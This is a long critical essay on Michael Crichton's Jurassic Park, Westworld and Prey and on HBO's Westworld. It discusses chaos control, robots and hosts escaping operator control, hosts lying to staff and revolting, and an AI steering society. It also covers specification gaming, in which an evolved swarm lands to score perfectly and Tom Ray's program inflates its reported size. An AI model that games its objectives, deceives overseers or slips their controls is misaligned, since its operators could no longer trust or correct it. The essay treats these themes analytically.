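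If the controller can change *r* by at most 0.1, the population must first come within about 0.01 of the fixed point. A chaotic population eventually wanders that close, typically after some dozens of steps, so nobody has to forecast it a hundred generations ahead. Sensitive dependence also helps the controller, because small pushes have large effects and are therefore enough to steer the system.

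Ott and colleagues tested the idea on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule with two variables. The wait for control, averaged over 128 random starts, grew steeply as they shrank the adjustments they allowed. When they added enough noise, the system stayed near the chosen point for long stretches but occasionally burst away and wandered chaotically before they regained control. The method does not require the system's equations, because the controller can work out the local behavior from a long record of measurements. Later that year, experimenters used it to control a chaotic ribbon of magnetic metal, switching the ribbon between two regular motions at will. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) then shortened the wait by using a chaotic system's sensitivity to steer it to a target, even with noise.

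These results refute the general principle. A system can be chaotic, unpredictable beyond a short horizon and under control, all at the same time.

### The best defense of Malcolm

Malcolm could accept all this and reply that Jurassic Park is nothing like a metal ribbon. Controlling a chaotic system requires knowing how it behaves near the chosen path and how it will respond to a nudge. In the laboratory, researchers learn this by watching the same system pass the same point repeatedly under the same rule. InGen's island has fifteen species, imported plants, tropical weather and a small staff, and Wu keeps replacing the animals with new versions, so the rule changes before anyone has time to learn it.

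The controller also needs accurate observations at every step, but the park's staff cannot even count their animals correctly. They also have no way to make fine adjustments, because Wu's trial and error is far too crude.

Waiting and failed attempts are also riskier in a park than in a laboratory. An experimenter can let a ribbon move chaotically until it comes near the desired motion, and no harm is done if a burst of noise then knocks it away. A park manager cannot wait for the raptors to go through all their possible behaviors, because they might escape on a supply ship.

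Containing animals with walls and limits, as a zookeeper does, looks far better suited to a park than trying to steer them precisely. But containment works only if the keeper knows what the animals can do, and InGen wrongly believed that its dinosaurs could not breed and would die without lysine supplements.

I think this is a good defense, but it has little to do with chaos.

The animals would breed however precisely InGen measured the island on opening day. With slightly different weather or one more compy, the frog DNA would still cause some females to turn into males. Sensitive dependence means that a tiny change at the start leads to a different outcome, but here the outcome would be much the same every time. The events of the weekend are closer to what chaos theory describes, because a slightly later storm might have let Nedry get back and switch the fences on before anyone noticed.

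Mathematicians and physicists who have written about the story make a similar distinction. Clader points out that a system can be unpredictable because it has too many variables to measure or because it involves chance, and she finds no particular reason in the film to blame chaos instead. In the film, Malcolm explains chaos by letting drops of water run off Sattler's hand. Carpineti (2023), in *Why Was Ian Malcolm, A Mathematician, Invited To Jurassic Park?*, quotes Robert Bishop, a professor of physics and philosophy, who considers this an example of complexity. Bishop takes Malcolm's real point to be that biology is too complex for anyone to foresee what frog DNA would do in a dinosaur. He doubts that confusing chaos with complexity did any harm, since people have to act under uncertainty in both cases.

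He is probably right about a film audience, but the difference matters to the argument because the two problems have different remedies. Sensitive dependence limits prediction, and more research extends that limit only slowly. A few years of breeding experiments on a small, closed site might have shown what the frog DNA would do.

### What remains of the argument

Malcolm says that nobody can predict the park, but he also predicts with great confidence that it will fail. The two claims are less inconsistent than they sound, because he is predicting the park's eventual outcome, not the events that lead to it. Similarly, Arnold cannot tell which way the bead of water will run, but he knows that it will end up off his hand.

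Malcolm's argument requires that escape be a state the park can reach, which chaos theory does not establish. The method of Ott and colleagues works because an uncontrolled chaotic system eventually comes close to every state within its range. If escape were one of those states, the same property would mean that the dinosaurs eventually got out. If the fences, the sea and the animals' biology put escape out of range, the dinosaurs could behave chaotically and never get out. Deciding which is true means examining the fences and the biology, which Malcolm did not do before writing his report.

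Malcolm's argument does support a weaker conclusion, that InGen could not know from its plans and models that the park would stay safe for years. Detailed forecasts of such a system eventually become unreliable, and its designers will have missed some of the ways its parts interact. Safety therefore has to come from wide margins, instruments that can reveal problems, and a staff able to correct mistakes and willing to close the park when they can't. InGen had very little of this, so it had no good grounds for opening. This falls far short of proving that nobody could ever run such a park, but an investor's lawyer sent to decide whether to shut it down would not have needed that proof.

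### Gould on the novel and the film

The film includes little of this argument. Slant Magazine complains that Spielberg reduced chaos theory to the idea that things are unpredictable, and quotes Crichton's 1993 explanation that a film like this was no place for long discussions of science. John Lienhard of the University of Houston read the novel after seeing the film, and describes it as a classical dialogue between Hammond and Malcolm, framed by the dinosaur chases.

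The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould reviewed the film and the novel in "Dinomania", published in The New York Review of Books in 1993. One of his main complaints was that the film changed Malcolm's argument. In the novel, as Gould reads it, Malcolm argues that the park has too many interacting parts for anyone to keep it stable. The film has him argue that people should not interfere with nature, an older moral that Gould was tired of. Gould writes in *The Monster's Human Nature* that Hollywood "knows only one theme" in its monster films, that technology must not go beyond an order set by God or nature, and that the films impose this theme on books with subtler things to say.

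The two arguments lead to different advice. If the park is unstable because its staff cannot see or correct what is happening, better instruments and smaller experiments would help. But if making dinosaurs is a trespass against nature, those measures would not help, and Hammond should not have made any.

One of Malcolm's lines in the film supports Gould's point. Malcolm tells Hammond that dinosaurs "had their shot, and nature selected them for extinction". A specialist in chaos should reject this claim, because an asteroid finished off the dinosaurs, and a very small change in its path, early enough, would have made it miss the Earth.

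Still, Gould's contrast is slightly overstated. The film keeps the drops of water, and the novel has plenty of the older moral. Crichton's Malcolm insists that he is not an environmentalist, but from his sickbed he says scientific discovery is always a violent assault on the natural world, and he cites the trash that astronauts left on the moon as evidence. The mathematics of unstable systems does not imply that view.

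## Westworld: machines their operators do not understand

Seventeen years before he published *Jurassic Park*, Crichton made *Westworld* (1973), a film about a resort that loses control of its attractions. The robots start to misbehave, the engineers cannot find out why, and the company keeps its guests in the park anyway. Unlike the failure in *Jurassic Park*, this one involves no sabotage or breeding.

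The film follows Peter Martin, a nervous lawyer on his first visit, and his friend John Blane, who has been before. In the saloon, a robot in black called the Gunslinger insults Martin until he draws and shoots it. Technicians in an underground control room direct such scenes from their consoles, and every night crews collect the fallen robots, repair them and put them back. Blane shows Martin that the revolver has a sensor that stops it from firing at anything warm, so he cannot shoot another guest by mistake.

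Busk (2016), in *Westworld*, asks why the robots' guns lack the sensor that protects guests from one another, and why Delos, the company that runs the resort, loads the guns with live ammunition at all. He considers this a plot hole, but it is also a weakness in the resort's design, because only the robots' own programming protects guests from the robots.

### A rising breakdown rate

In a staff meeting transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*, the chief supervisor reports that Delos has had 0.3 malfunctions per day since opening day, as its computers predicted. About six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World began to rise, and it doubled in a week. More of the faults were also "central", whereas most earlier ones had been minor or peripheral. The engineers corrected a humidity problem, but the rate kept climbing. Medieval World then began to have trouble, followed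 by Western World. The supervisor thinks the pattern resembles an infectious disease spreading from one area to the next.

His colleagues reply that the data can be ordered in many ways, and that a disease of machinery is hard to believe in. Their doubts would have been reasonable in the first week. If the figure of 0.3 malfunctions a day covers the whole resort, Delos expected about two a week, and chance alone would produce four or more in roughly one week out of six. Chance is a much poorer explanation for six weeks of trouble in three zones, during which the kind of fault also changed.

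Later writers have used the word "virus" for the problem, though nobody at the meeting does. FictionMachine's *Have we got a vacation for you* (2017) calls the scene one of the earliest references to computer viruses on screen, and possibly the first. A virus would give the engineers something to look for, but the supervisor knows only that the malfunctions follow the pattern of an epidemic. He never learns what is spreading or how.

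### Machines designed by machines

The supervisor then explains why an ordinary investigation may not help. He says the robots are almost as complicated as living organisms, and in some cases "they've been designed by other computers". He admits that "we don't know exactly how they work."

An engineer who has designed a machine knows what each part is for and can trace a fault to its cause. If a computer designed the machine, the engineers may know only what they asked for and how the machine performed in tests. They can still replace parts. The night crew at Delos, for example, discusses gyroscopes and balance units with confidence. But the crew cannot explain how those parts together produce a robot's decisions, so it cannot say what has changed when a robot makes a bad one.

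The supervisor's description fits a neural network more closely than it fits robots building robots. A network's developers choose its structure and training data, but an automatic process sets the huge number of internal values that determine what it does. People who retell the scene often make it about manufacturing. Den of Geek's *Westworld Was the First Draft of Jurassic Park* describes robots constructing more robots, and KQED (2018) compares the film to a Japanese company whose factory robots build other robots. Those robots may be following drawings that people understand.

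### From the snake to the sealed room

A robot rattlesnake bites Blane, although it is programmed not to strike. The engineers examine it overnight and find that its logic circuits failed to respond, but they find no damage, tampering or clue to the cause. Somebody proposes closing the resort for a month, but somebody else calls that rash. They agree to turn new guests away by pretending to be overbooked, and to look after the guests already there. This limits the number of people at risk, but nobody warns the current guests, who remain among machines that the staff cannot explain.

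The same night, technicians repair the Gunslinger after Martin shoots it again, and they also install new infrared vision and sharpen its hearing. It later uses these senses to hunt him.

In Medieval World, a robot maid refuses a guest's advances, though Delos made her for sex. The technicians again find nothing wrong. One asks whether the resort will shut down and is told that the directors think closing now would hurt tourist confidence. Splice Today's *Slip Into This House* compares the decision to stay open to a town's decision in *Jaws*, released two years later, to keep its beach open despite a shark.

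The next morning, the Black Knight, another robot, kills a guest in a sword fight. The control room orders an immediate shutdown, but the circuits do not respond. The staff cut the robots' power, which has no effect either, and then cut the main grid. Nobody mentions until then that the robots are running on stored charge. Some will begin to run down in an hour, and others can last twelve. A colleague gives these figures as soon as someone asks, so Delos had the information but had not used it to plan a shutdown.

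The control room's doors and ventilation, unlike the robots, depend on the grid. After the staff cut the power, they cannot restore it because the relays have frozen, and they suffocate behind doors they cannot open. In the *Jurassic Park* restart, the staff also cut the power without working out what else depends on it.

Blane meets the Gunslinger in the street and expects to win as usual, but it shoots him dead. It then follows Martin through the other worlds and the tunnels beneath them. Martin damages its eyes with acid, hides from its infrared sensors among burning torches, and finally sets it on fire.

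### A killer without a motive

Crichton gives the Gunslinger no reason for any of this. It makes a few taunts in the saloon and, after killing Blane, tells Martin to draw. Some shots are from its point of view, but they show only what it detects, not what it wants. Williamson's *An Escape into Reality* explains that the filmmaker John Whitney Jr. used a computer to break these shots into 3,600 rectangles, which reduce Martin to a moving patch of color. On the *Westworld* page of his official website, Crichton recalls his reasoning: "to show the point of view of a machine, use a machine".

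The robot's lack of a motive suits Crichton's claim that the film was as much about the decision to keep the resort open as about the robot. A robot with a grievance would have drawn attention away from the managers. A motive would also have given viewers an explanation the engineers lack, and the engineers' ignorance is the main reason the resort should have closed.

In their article *Westworld* (1975), in the film journal Jump Cut, Mead and Applebaum argue that the missing cause has the opposite effect. They say Crichton first exposes a company that sells degrading fantasies and takes risks for profit, and then drops the subject. By the end, in their view, the directors and technicians are innocent victims of an "inexplicable robot disease", and a good man is fighting an evil machine. The second half of the film largely supports their reading. The directors who refused to close the park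 never appear, and according to HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (40)* (2020), the chase takes up a third of the film.

Busk says the robots begin "functioning too well" rather than malfunctioning. Delos promised guests realistic danger without the risk of harm, and now the risk is real too. This reading fits much of what happens, since real rattlesnakes bite, real knights kill their opponents, and a real maid might well refuse a guest she dislikes. The gunslinger also needs no motive, because his job is to pick fights and win them. But the reading does not explain why some robots simply fell over in the weeks before, which looks like ordinary failure.

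Other critics see the robots' violence as a revolt. *Cult Movie Review Westworld 1973* (Reflections on Film and Television, 2011) finds hints that the robots are becoming aware of their rights, and considers their uprising justified by the guests' cruelty. Williamson also interprets the glitch as a sign of life and thinks the Gunslinger is asserting its autonomy. Both views appear on Crichton's website, where the synopsis gives "a programming error" as the cause and Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the HBO series, describes the robot as "hellbent on vengeance".

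The film gives little evidence that the robots want revenge. No robot mentions its treatment. The last one Martin meets, a woman chained in a dungeon and begging for help, short-circuits when he gives her water. She was playing a damsel in distress while other robots killed the guests, so there is no sign that the robots share a cause. SF Encyclopedia's hostile entry on *Westworld* calls the Gunslinger a figure from a monster movie, "not Spartacus". Viewers can still easily imagine a grievance, because they have watched guests shoot and use robots that look exactly like people and are played by human actors.

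### How the HBO park controls its hosts

Nolan and Lisa Joy made the grievance part of the story. According to *Westworld Producers On Making The Androids The Protagonists* (2016), they wanted to "turn the original movie inside-out". Most of the first season takes place in the 2050s, in a park whose androids, called hosts, are far more lifelike than Crichton's. The company, again called Delos, controls them in several ways.

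Every host lives in a scripted loop. Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter, wakes up, greets her father on the porch and rides into town, where she meets her sweetheart, Teddy, who is also a host. She can improvise, so guests can interrupt the story. Some of them kill Teddy and rape Dolores. The staff then repair both hosts, and the loop begins again.

The staff also wipe the hosts' memories after each death, as WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018) explains. They can stop a host with a spoken command. In the first episode, the park's founder, Robert Ford, pauses an old host with a phrase about a "deep and dreamless slumber", as Logos Con Carne's *Westworld* (2018) describes. The hosts are supposed to answer truthfully in diagnostic interviews. Their programming forbids them to hurt any living thing, and the park's guns can destroy a host but only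 bruise a guest.

The loops depend on the memory wipes. A host that cannot remember yesterday cannot notice that today is the same, hold a grudge or learn from a failed escape. The other controls are also more secure if the host does not know about them. The wipes, which Delos treats as routine maintenance, keep the hosts from finding out that they are machines.

Ford's latest update weakens them. He wants the hosts to have more natural gestures, which he calls reveries, such as absently touching a lip. Starry Mag's *Westworld* describes the code making one host behave as if she had subconscious memories. The update can do this because a wipe only blocks access to a host's old memories, which remain until something overwrites them. The new code lets the host draw on them again.

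The consequences are much larger than a few gestures. Dolores's father finds a photograph of a modern city and breaks down. Before the staff take him away, he whispers to Dolores, "These violent delights have violent ends", a line from *Romeo and Juliet*. She later repeats it to Maeve, who runs the brothel, and Maeve begins to remember too. The audience sees part of how this spreads from one host to another, something Crichton's engineers never learned about the disease in their machines.

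The staff of the HBO park respond somewhat better than Crichton's managers. They decide to withdraw the hosts that have the update, though one employee warns, in a scene that The New Republic's *Westworld's Trigger Warnings* quotes, that pulling 200 at once would ruin the guests' stories. They disguise the recall as a bloody robbery and keep the park open. They also interview Dolores, who assures them that she would never hurt a living thing but swats a fly at the end of the first episode.

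Maeve gets furthest by her own efforts. She learns to wake up in the repair shop, then persuades and threatens two technicians into raising her intelligence and changing her settings. By the time she tries to leave the park, the voice commands no longer work on her.

### Ford's plan and the hosts' claim

In the season finale, Ford turns out to have intended the revolt. Williamson writes that Ford has spent decades secretly designing the hosts' search for answers so that it would end in rebellion. Ford's late partner, Arnold, had come to believe that the hosts could become conscious. He tried to keep the park from opening by adding a violent character's personality to Dolores and having her destroy the other hosts and kill him. Ford opened the park anyway, but he later came to share Arnold's view.

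At a gala for the company's board, which is forcing him out, Ford announces a new story about "the birth of a new people". He says it will begin with a killing, "this time by choice". Dolores shoots him in the head, and the hosts open fire on the guests. In *Westworld's New Romantics*, Fest describes her killing of Ford as Dolores's "first apparently self-interested act".

The finale reveals that the reveries were part of a plan. They had looked like a careless update with unforeseen effects, the kind of accident Crichton might have written. Delos loses control because its chief designer, Ford, is working against it. Dennis Nedry also betrays his employer in *Jurassic Park*, but he does it for money, while Ford acts for the hosts.

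It also gives the hosts a moral claim that the Gunslinger never had. If they are conscious, Delos has been selling the chance to murder and rape people, and killing to escape may be self-defense. If not, the finale shows a malfunction. A Digital Trends reviewer objected that the series expects viewers to side with characters who may not be conscious against people who think they are running a theme park, and compared this to cheering for the animatronics at Disneyland to kill the staff.

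The objection is right about what the argument depends on, but it is a weak description of the season. Dolores and Maeve remember, grieve, deceive and change their minds, and Nolan and Joy show much of this from the two characters' points of view. Within the story, viewers have about as much evidence that Dolores and Maeve have minds as they have for the human characters.

If Ford wrote the revolt, the hosts may only have exchanged one script for another. Maeve learns that somebody programmed her escape, including recruiting allies and taking the train out of the park. She then gets off the train to look for a host who was once her daughter, which seems to be the first thing she does outside the plan. Whether Dolores acts independently is less clear, because Ford has again given her the role of the violent character.

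Critics also disagree about whether to admire the rebellion. Fest argues that viewers should resist the finale's temptation to cheer for Ford as the hosts' ally. Ford believes that humans cannot improve and puts his hope in their replacements, a view that leaves no reason to make human society fairer. Literary Hub's *Bad Old Ideas in a Brave New World* objects to Dolores's part in the rebellion, arguing that a woman who goes from damsel to desperado is an old story and that the show's writers could have imagined something stranger for an immortal machine.

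### Rehoboam and the control of human society

The third season (2020) moves outside the park, and the controlled system is human society. Engerraund Serac and his brother have built Rehoboam, a machine that collects data on nearly everyone, predicts how their lives will go, and steers them to keep society stable. Serac survived the nuclear destruction of Paris as a boy and believes that humanity will destroy itself without such guidance. Most people don't know they are being steered, and think that what happens in their work and relationships is their own doing or bad luck.

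Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction, cannot find a better job. Dolores, who has escaped from the park, shows him that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself and keeps him from good work and marriage because it rates him a poor investment. These restrictions make his suicide more likely, so even if the prediction came true, it would be poor evidence that Caleb could not have lived differently.

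Ian Malcolm claims in *Jurassic Park* that nobody can control what they cannot predict. Serac uses control to make people easier to predict, by restricting what they can do. His organization tries to recondition the "outliers", whose behavior Rehoboam cannot forecast, and puts many of the others in suspended animation when this fails.

Dolores breaks the system by sending people their own files. Riots follow, partly because people now know what the machine predicts they will do and can refuse to do it. The reveries had a similar effect on the hosts, since in both cases control depended on those being controlled not knowing about it.

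Serac turns out to have been taking instructions from Rehoboam through an earpiece. He built the machine to direct humanity and ended up repeating its words, so he has lost control without any breakdown or revolt. Caleb gains command of Rehoboam and orders it to erase itself. In the fourth and last season, hosts run a city whose human inhabitants live in loops, as the hosts once did in the park.

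### Malfunction and rebellion compared

| | The 1973 film | The first season of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Never found; a fault seems to spread among the robots | An update restores old memories, and its designer wants a revolt |
| Warning signs | A rising breakdown rate, a snakebite, a refusal | Hosts recall past lives, break down and lie to the staff |
| Who is to blame | Managers who stay open without understanding the fault | Guests and a company that abuse the hosts, and Ford for planning the killings |
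| Whom the audience sides with | Martin, the hunted guest | Dolores, Maeve and the other hosts |

Tim Stanley, in the Catholic Herald, thought the change of sympathy reflected the times. He saw the film as a warning about depending on technology, and the series as asking viewers to identify with the androids in an age when the real and the synthetic have blurred. Storytelling technique also explains part of the change. The Week's *HBO's Westworld will make you question your own humanity* points out that the first episode introduces Teddy as a handsome newcomer arriving by train, so viewers assume he is a guest. By the time a real guest kills him, they already sympathize with him.

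Some critics also saw problems with sympathizing with Martin. The New Republic places the film among Vietnam-era stories about men who fear they have gone soft. Mead and Applebaum also connect it to Vietnam, but they see the robots as a subject people whom the guests exploit because they are supposedly less than human. On that reading, the film already depicted a revolt of the oppressed, told from the side of the people who put it down. Mead and Applebaum thought Crichton was unaware of this. Their reading plausibly explains why the film feels uncomfortable, though it explains more about the guests than about why the machines fail.

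Crichton's film and the HBO series call for different precautions. In the film, Delos needed a way to stop a robot even if it did not respond to commands, control room doors that opened by hand, and managers willing to close the park when engineers could not explain a fault. In the series, the same measures would have made guests safer but would also have helped Delos keep conscious beings captive.

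## Prey: a swarm that evolves

The engineers in *Westworld* cannot explain robots that computers designed. In *Prey*, the company Xymos leaves part of the design of its microscopic flying machines to evolution. It releases them hoping they will get better at staying together in the wind.

Jack Forman, the narrator, is an unemployed programmer who looks after three children while his wife, Julia, works long hours as a vice president at Xymos. She has become secretive and bad-tempered, and he suspects an affair. After she crashes her car, Jack goes to the company's desert plant as a consultant, because its machines run on a program he wrote in his old job.

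### A camera made of particles

The Pentagon wanted a flying camera that no enemy could shoot down. Xymos proposed a cloud of tiny machines that would work together as a camera and let bullets pass straight through.

Xymos first had to find a way to make enough of the particles. A few hundred grams of material contain roughly 10²⁵ atoms, and a machine that placed a million atoms every second would take more than 300 billion years to finish. The company therefore uses bacteria for most of the production. Vats of *E. coli* produce 27 kinds of molecule, which combine into "assemblers", molecular machines that build other molecules. The assemblers attach to bacteria and turn what the bacteria produce into finished particles, each with a computer, a little memory and a solar cell. Jack worries because *E. coli* can live in people. Ricky Morse, who runs the plant, answers that it is cheap to grow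 and well understood.

No particle controls the others, and according to SuperSummary's study guide *Prey*, independent agents can influence one another so strongly that they stray from their task. A programmer in the novel compares them to a five-year-old sent to change his clothes. Jack had dealt with this problem in a program called PREDPREY. He noticed that hungry predators do not get distracted, studied how lions, hyenas and ants hunt, and programmed the same persistence into his agents. Xymos used PREDPREY to keep the particles working as a camera.

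### What Xymos decided and what followed

The cloud cannot hold its position in wind, so the Pentagon cancels the contract, and Xymos has six weeks to win it back. Ricky tells Jack that contractors left the filter out of one of the plant's main vents, and that a swarm formed from the material that blew into the desert. It has been living there for ten days, and nobody can control it.

This is a cover story. At the end of the novel, Jack finds an e-mail from Ricky to Julia that, according to SuperSummary, shows they planned the release and hoped the swarm would solve the wind problem by itself. Julia's share of the blame is hard to judge, because particles had infected her and may already have been affecting her mind.

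The swarm learns to stay together by sinking lower in strong gusts. It kills a rabbit, and Jack's colleagues work out that bacteria multiplying in the carcass are supplying material for new particles. Within a day the swarm has developed vision, followed human tracks, killed two members of Jack's team and begun to imitate people's shapes. That night Jack finds several swarms in a cave, where they share power and run their own assembly line. Another strain lives inside Julia, Ricky and others at the plant and controls what they do. Jack destroys this strain with a virus that attacks the bacteria.

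| Decision at Xymos | Purpose | Result that nobody chose |
|---|---|---|
| Make parts with *E. coli* | Cheap, reliable production | A dead animal can serve as a factory |
| Fit solar cells | Flight away from the plant | Cutting the plant's electric field no longer stops the particles |
| Use PREDPREY | Agents that stick to a task | They pursue animals and people |
| Release a swarm | A solution to the wind problem | It multiplies, and its descendants hunt |
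| Hide the release, and part of the code, from Jack | Saving the contract | His team goes outside without knowing what the swarm can do |

Julia and Ricky did not want a predator, but they chose to let a self-copying machine change in a place where they could not stop it. The e-mail shows that the disaster resulted from this gamble and was not a maintenance accident caused by a missing filter. Their choice is much closer to the *Westworld* managers' decision to keep their resort open than to Nedry's theft in *Jurassic Park*.

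### Flocks without a leader

The plot relies on two ideas from computing, which the novel tends to treat as one. One is emergence, group behavior that arises from simple local rules even though no single rule specifies it.

The standard example is a flock of birds. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, produced lifelike flocks on screen by giving each simulated bird three rules about its nearest neighbors:

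- Separation: steer away from neighbors that are too close.
- Alignment: match the neighbors' average direction and speed.
- Cohesion: steer toward the neighbors' average position.

At each moment, the program adds the three together to decide how a bird's velocity should change. If **p** and **v** are the bird's position and velocity, and **p̄** and **v̄** are the averages for its neighbors, one simple version is:

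change in **v** = a**s** + b(**v̄** − **v**) + c(**p̄** − **p**)

Here **s** points away from neighbors that are too close, and the numbers a, b and c set the strength of each rule. If c is too small, the flock drifts apart. The birds turn together even though the formula contains no leader and no description of a flock.

In *Prey (2002)*, the roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) recognizes Reynolds's influence on the novel. Crichton's reading list includes a book she co-edited. She defines a robot swarm as a large number of identical robots with no central control, which coordinate only weakly and may not be aware of one another. At first, the novel's particles fit this definition well.

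In an interview on his official website's page for *Prey*, Crichton says of such programs that "the ultimate behavior of all these agents is unpredictable". That is too strong, because anyone who has run Reynolds's program knows that a flock will form. Its birds also never learn, because their rules stay the same.

### Evolution with a badly chosen score

Crichton needed an evolutionary algorithm to make the swarm improve. This procedure makes varied copies of a program, scores them, keeps the best and copies those with further small changes. The designer has to decide how to score the copies but does not have to know what a good solution looks like.

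Suppose a designer wants a camera swarm that flies ten meters up and holds together in wind. The score is the percentage of particles still in the cloud after a gust. Each program contains a single number, the height *h* at which the swarm flies in a gust, and because wind is weaker near the ground, the score works out as 100 − 8*h*. The algorithm keeps the two best of four programs and makes two copies of each, one set a meter higher and the other a meter lower. (Real algorithms make the changes at random.)

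| Generation | Heights (meters) | Scores | Heights kept |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 20, 28, 36, 44 | 8, 7 |
| 2 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 28, 36, 44, 52 | 7, 6 |
| 3 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 36, 44, 52, 60 | 6, 5 |
| 8 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 76, 84, 92, 100 | 1, 0 |

By the eighth generation, one program has a perfect score, but its swarm is lying on the ground, where it is useless as an aerial camera. The algorithm has worked correctly. The designer wanted the swarm to fly better but scored programs only on how well it stayed together, and landing was the easiest way to do that.

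Something similar happened to the biologist Tom Ray, who bred small self-copying programs inside a computer. In some of his runs, bigger programs received more processor time so that size would neither help nor hurt them. A 36-instruction program then evolved that measured its own size, doubled the figure, and so received the processor time meant for a 72-instruction program.

Murphy puts the fictional company's failure in this class. She writes that its scientists did not think through what they were asking the system to optimize, which is a familiar problem in real machine learning. Releasing the swarms makes the problem worse. In the laboratory, Xymos could have scored each swarm on its filming and discarded any that attacked something. Once they are in the desert, the swarms that leave the most copies become common, whether or not they can film. Holding together in wind helps them do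 this, but so does finding more material to build with, and Jack's program had already given them hunting behavior.

### The warning in the introduction

The novel's introduction is called "Artificial Evolution in the Twenty-first Century". In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Dust Bites Another One*, Crichton predicts that sometime this century "our self-deluded recklessness will collide with our growing technological power". He complains that each generation blames earlier mistakes on less able minds and then makes its own mistakes. He particularly worries that somebody will create evolving organisms before governments have rules for them.

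Crichton took much of this from Farmer and Belin (1990), a paper in *Artificial Life* by a physicist and a lawyer. They expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to appear within fifty to a hundred years. These organisms would evolve much faster than natural ones, they thought, because designers could deliberately pass on improvements an organism acquired during its life, while natural evolution depends mostly on useful mutations.

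Crichton uses Farmer and Belin's prediction as an epigraph. In the version reproduced in a weblog post, *Book Review* (2005), the quotation stops just before they say that such organisms could become "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". Leaving out the second possibility makes the passage gloomier than the original. Farmer and Belin also describe programs that evolve in a closed environment, without access to the rest of the computer, and say that all responsible researchers take this precaution. Xymos did the reverse, and at the end of the novel Jack draws the same distinction between releasing agents in a computer's memory and releasing them in the real world.

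The swarm reflects an older fear that engineers call "grey goo". In the 1980s Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular machines, warned that an assembler able to copy itself from ordinary materials might spread out of control and consume living things. If each copy takes a thousand seconds, one machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. But doubling continues only while the machines have material and energy, and critics of the novel focused on whether they could get either.

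### Too small to fly fast

The physicist Freeman Dyson reviewed *Prey* for The New York Review of Books in 2003. He noted that Julia's machines are small enough to swim through the finest blood vessels, yet in the desert they fly as fast as Jack can run. Air becomes more of an obstacle as a flyer shrinks, and for a machine the size of a red blood cell, flying would be like a person swimming through molasses. Dyson estimated that top speed is roughly proportional to length, and his generous limit for the machines was a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". He concluded that they would have to be as large as insects to behave like a swarm of insects.

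He added that sunlight could not power them even if they used all of it. A rough calculation supports him on running, though it leaves more room for slow flight than his speed limit does. For a very small sphere of radius *r* moving at speed *v* through air of viscosity η, the power needed to overcome drag is:

P = 6πηrv²

A spherical machine seven thousandths of a millimeter across needs about 30 billionths of a watt to move at five meters per second, a good running pace. Full desert sunlight delivers about 38 billionths of a watt to it. The machine would have to turn nearly four-fifths of that light into forward motion, far more than any real solar cell and propeller could manage. Power rises with the square of speed at this scale, as Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* confirms, so a machine that converted 1 percent of the light into motion could still reach about half a meter per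 second. That is slower than a light breeze, and machines inside a dense cloud would be in shade.

This objection undermines the evolution plot as well as the chase scenes. Evolution can only select among behaviors the machines are physically capable of, and no change of program would let such slow flyers hold their position against wind. Xymos's gamble would probably have failed on the first windy day because the swarm would have scattered.

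### Copying, learning and control

In *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you* (Nanotechnology Now, 2003), Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology found a different gap in the novel. Assemblers and bacteria make the particles, which do not copy themselves. The swarm can therefore evolve only if a particle that happens to have a better program can pass it to the next batch, and Crichton never explains how it would. Phoenix also noted that the particles' electronics need gallium and arsenic, which are scarce in a desert and scarcer in a human body.

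The swarm's speed of learning is also doubtful. In *Crichton's "Prey"*, a post to a mailing list for people who build simulations, Railsback (2005) objected that a brain learns quickly because its parts have lasting connections, whereas a population of simple organisms learns only through birth, death and selection. North (2005), replying under the same title, allowed that simple agents could in theory together form a general-purpose computer, but said that nobody really knew how to engineer one to do a particular job. In 2019, Murphy still saw no scientific account of how a swarm would get from the intelligence of an insect colony to deliberate reasoning. Language models have since shown that very simple units can together form a system that reasons. But training adjusts the connections among those units while the network's layout stays the same, and a cloud of drifting particles has no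 obvious equivalent.

Nanotechnologists also replied that sensible design would prevent runaway replication. Drexler and colleagues at the Foresight Institute, which he set up to promote safe nanotechnology, had already drafted guidelines. According to the physician C. Christopher Hook's summary in Christianity Today's *Let Us Prey* (2003), they call for machines that cannot reproduce or even function on their own in nature, ways to detect and shut them down, and strong prohibitions on anything that would let them mutate. A machine that needs a rare chemical or a broadcast signal to copy itself stops replicating when it leaves the plant.

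Phoenix thought that grey goo would be harder to design than the Space Shuttle, and that a failing company could not produce it in weeks by altering another product. Hook reports that the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, though enthusiastic about nanotechnology in general, rejected self-copying nanorobots as impossible. Freitas took the possibility more seriously in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, his analysis of machines that eat the living world. He found that careful monitoring could detect an outbreak early enough to mount a defense in every case he examined.

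These are good reasons not to expect grey goo by accident, but they are weaker when people behave as they do in the novel. Xymos staff detect the problem early and watch the swarm on camera for days, but they use the time to protect the contract. The Foresight guidelines would have prevented the disaster, as Hook says, but no law required anyone to follow them. Phoenix argues that real scientists would hardly be tempted to release evolving machines, because evolution does not work as magically as Crichton imagines. Phoenix assumes that the scientists would know this and would not be six weeks from ruin, as Xymos is.

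### What survives the objections

Together, the replies reject as implausible the swarm's fast flight, its multiplying in carcasses, its learning by the hour, and the particles that take over people's minds. Readers of *Prey* therefore had little reason to fear a cloud of nanorobots. Phoenix worried that such fear would spread to real nanotechnology, which governments and campaigners were already debating how to regulate.

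The replies do not rule out the mistake about objectives, which can happen without nanotechnology. Any automatic search for good scores can find a solution its designer would reject, and the designer is more likely to catch it in a closed test than after release. Dyson listed the book's technical faults but decided they did not matter, because Julia is a believable person who pushes ahead with a risky technology to save her company. He compared the book to Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), a novel about nuclear war that gets most of its physics wrong but made readers understand that such a war meant death.

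Dyson thought the true message of *Prey* was that biological knowledge could be as dangerous in this century as nuclear weapons were in the last. He was partly substituting his own warning for the book's, which is about machines that evolve, but the change fixes the worst flaw in the plot. Bacteria and viruses can already copy themselves, mutate and live on what they find around them without needing gallium.

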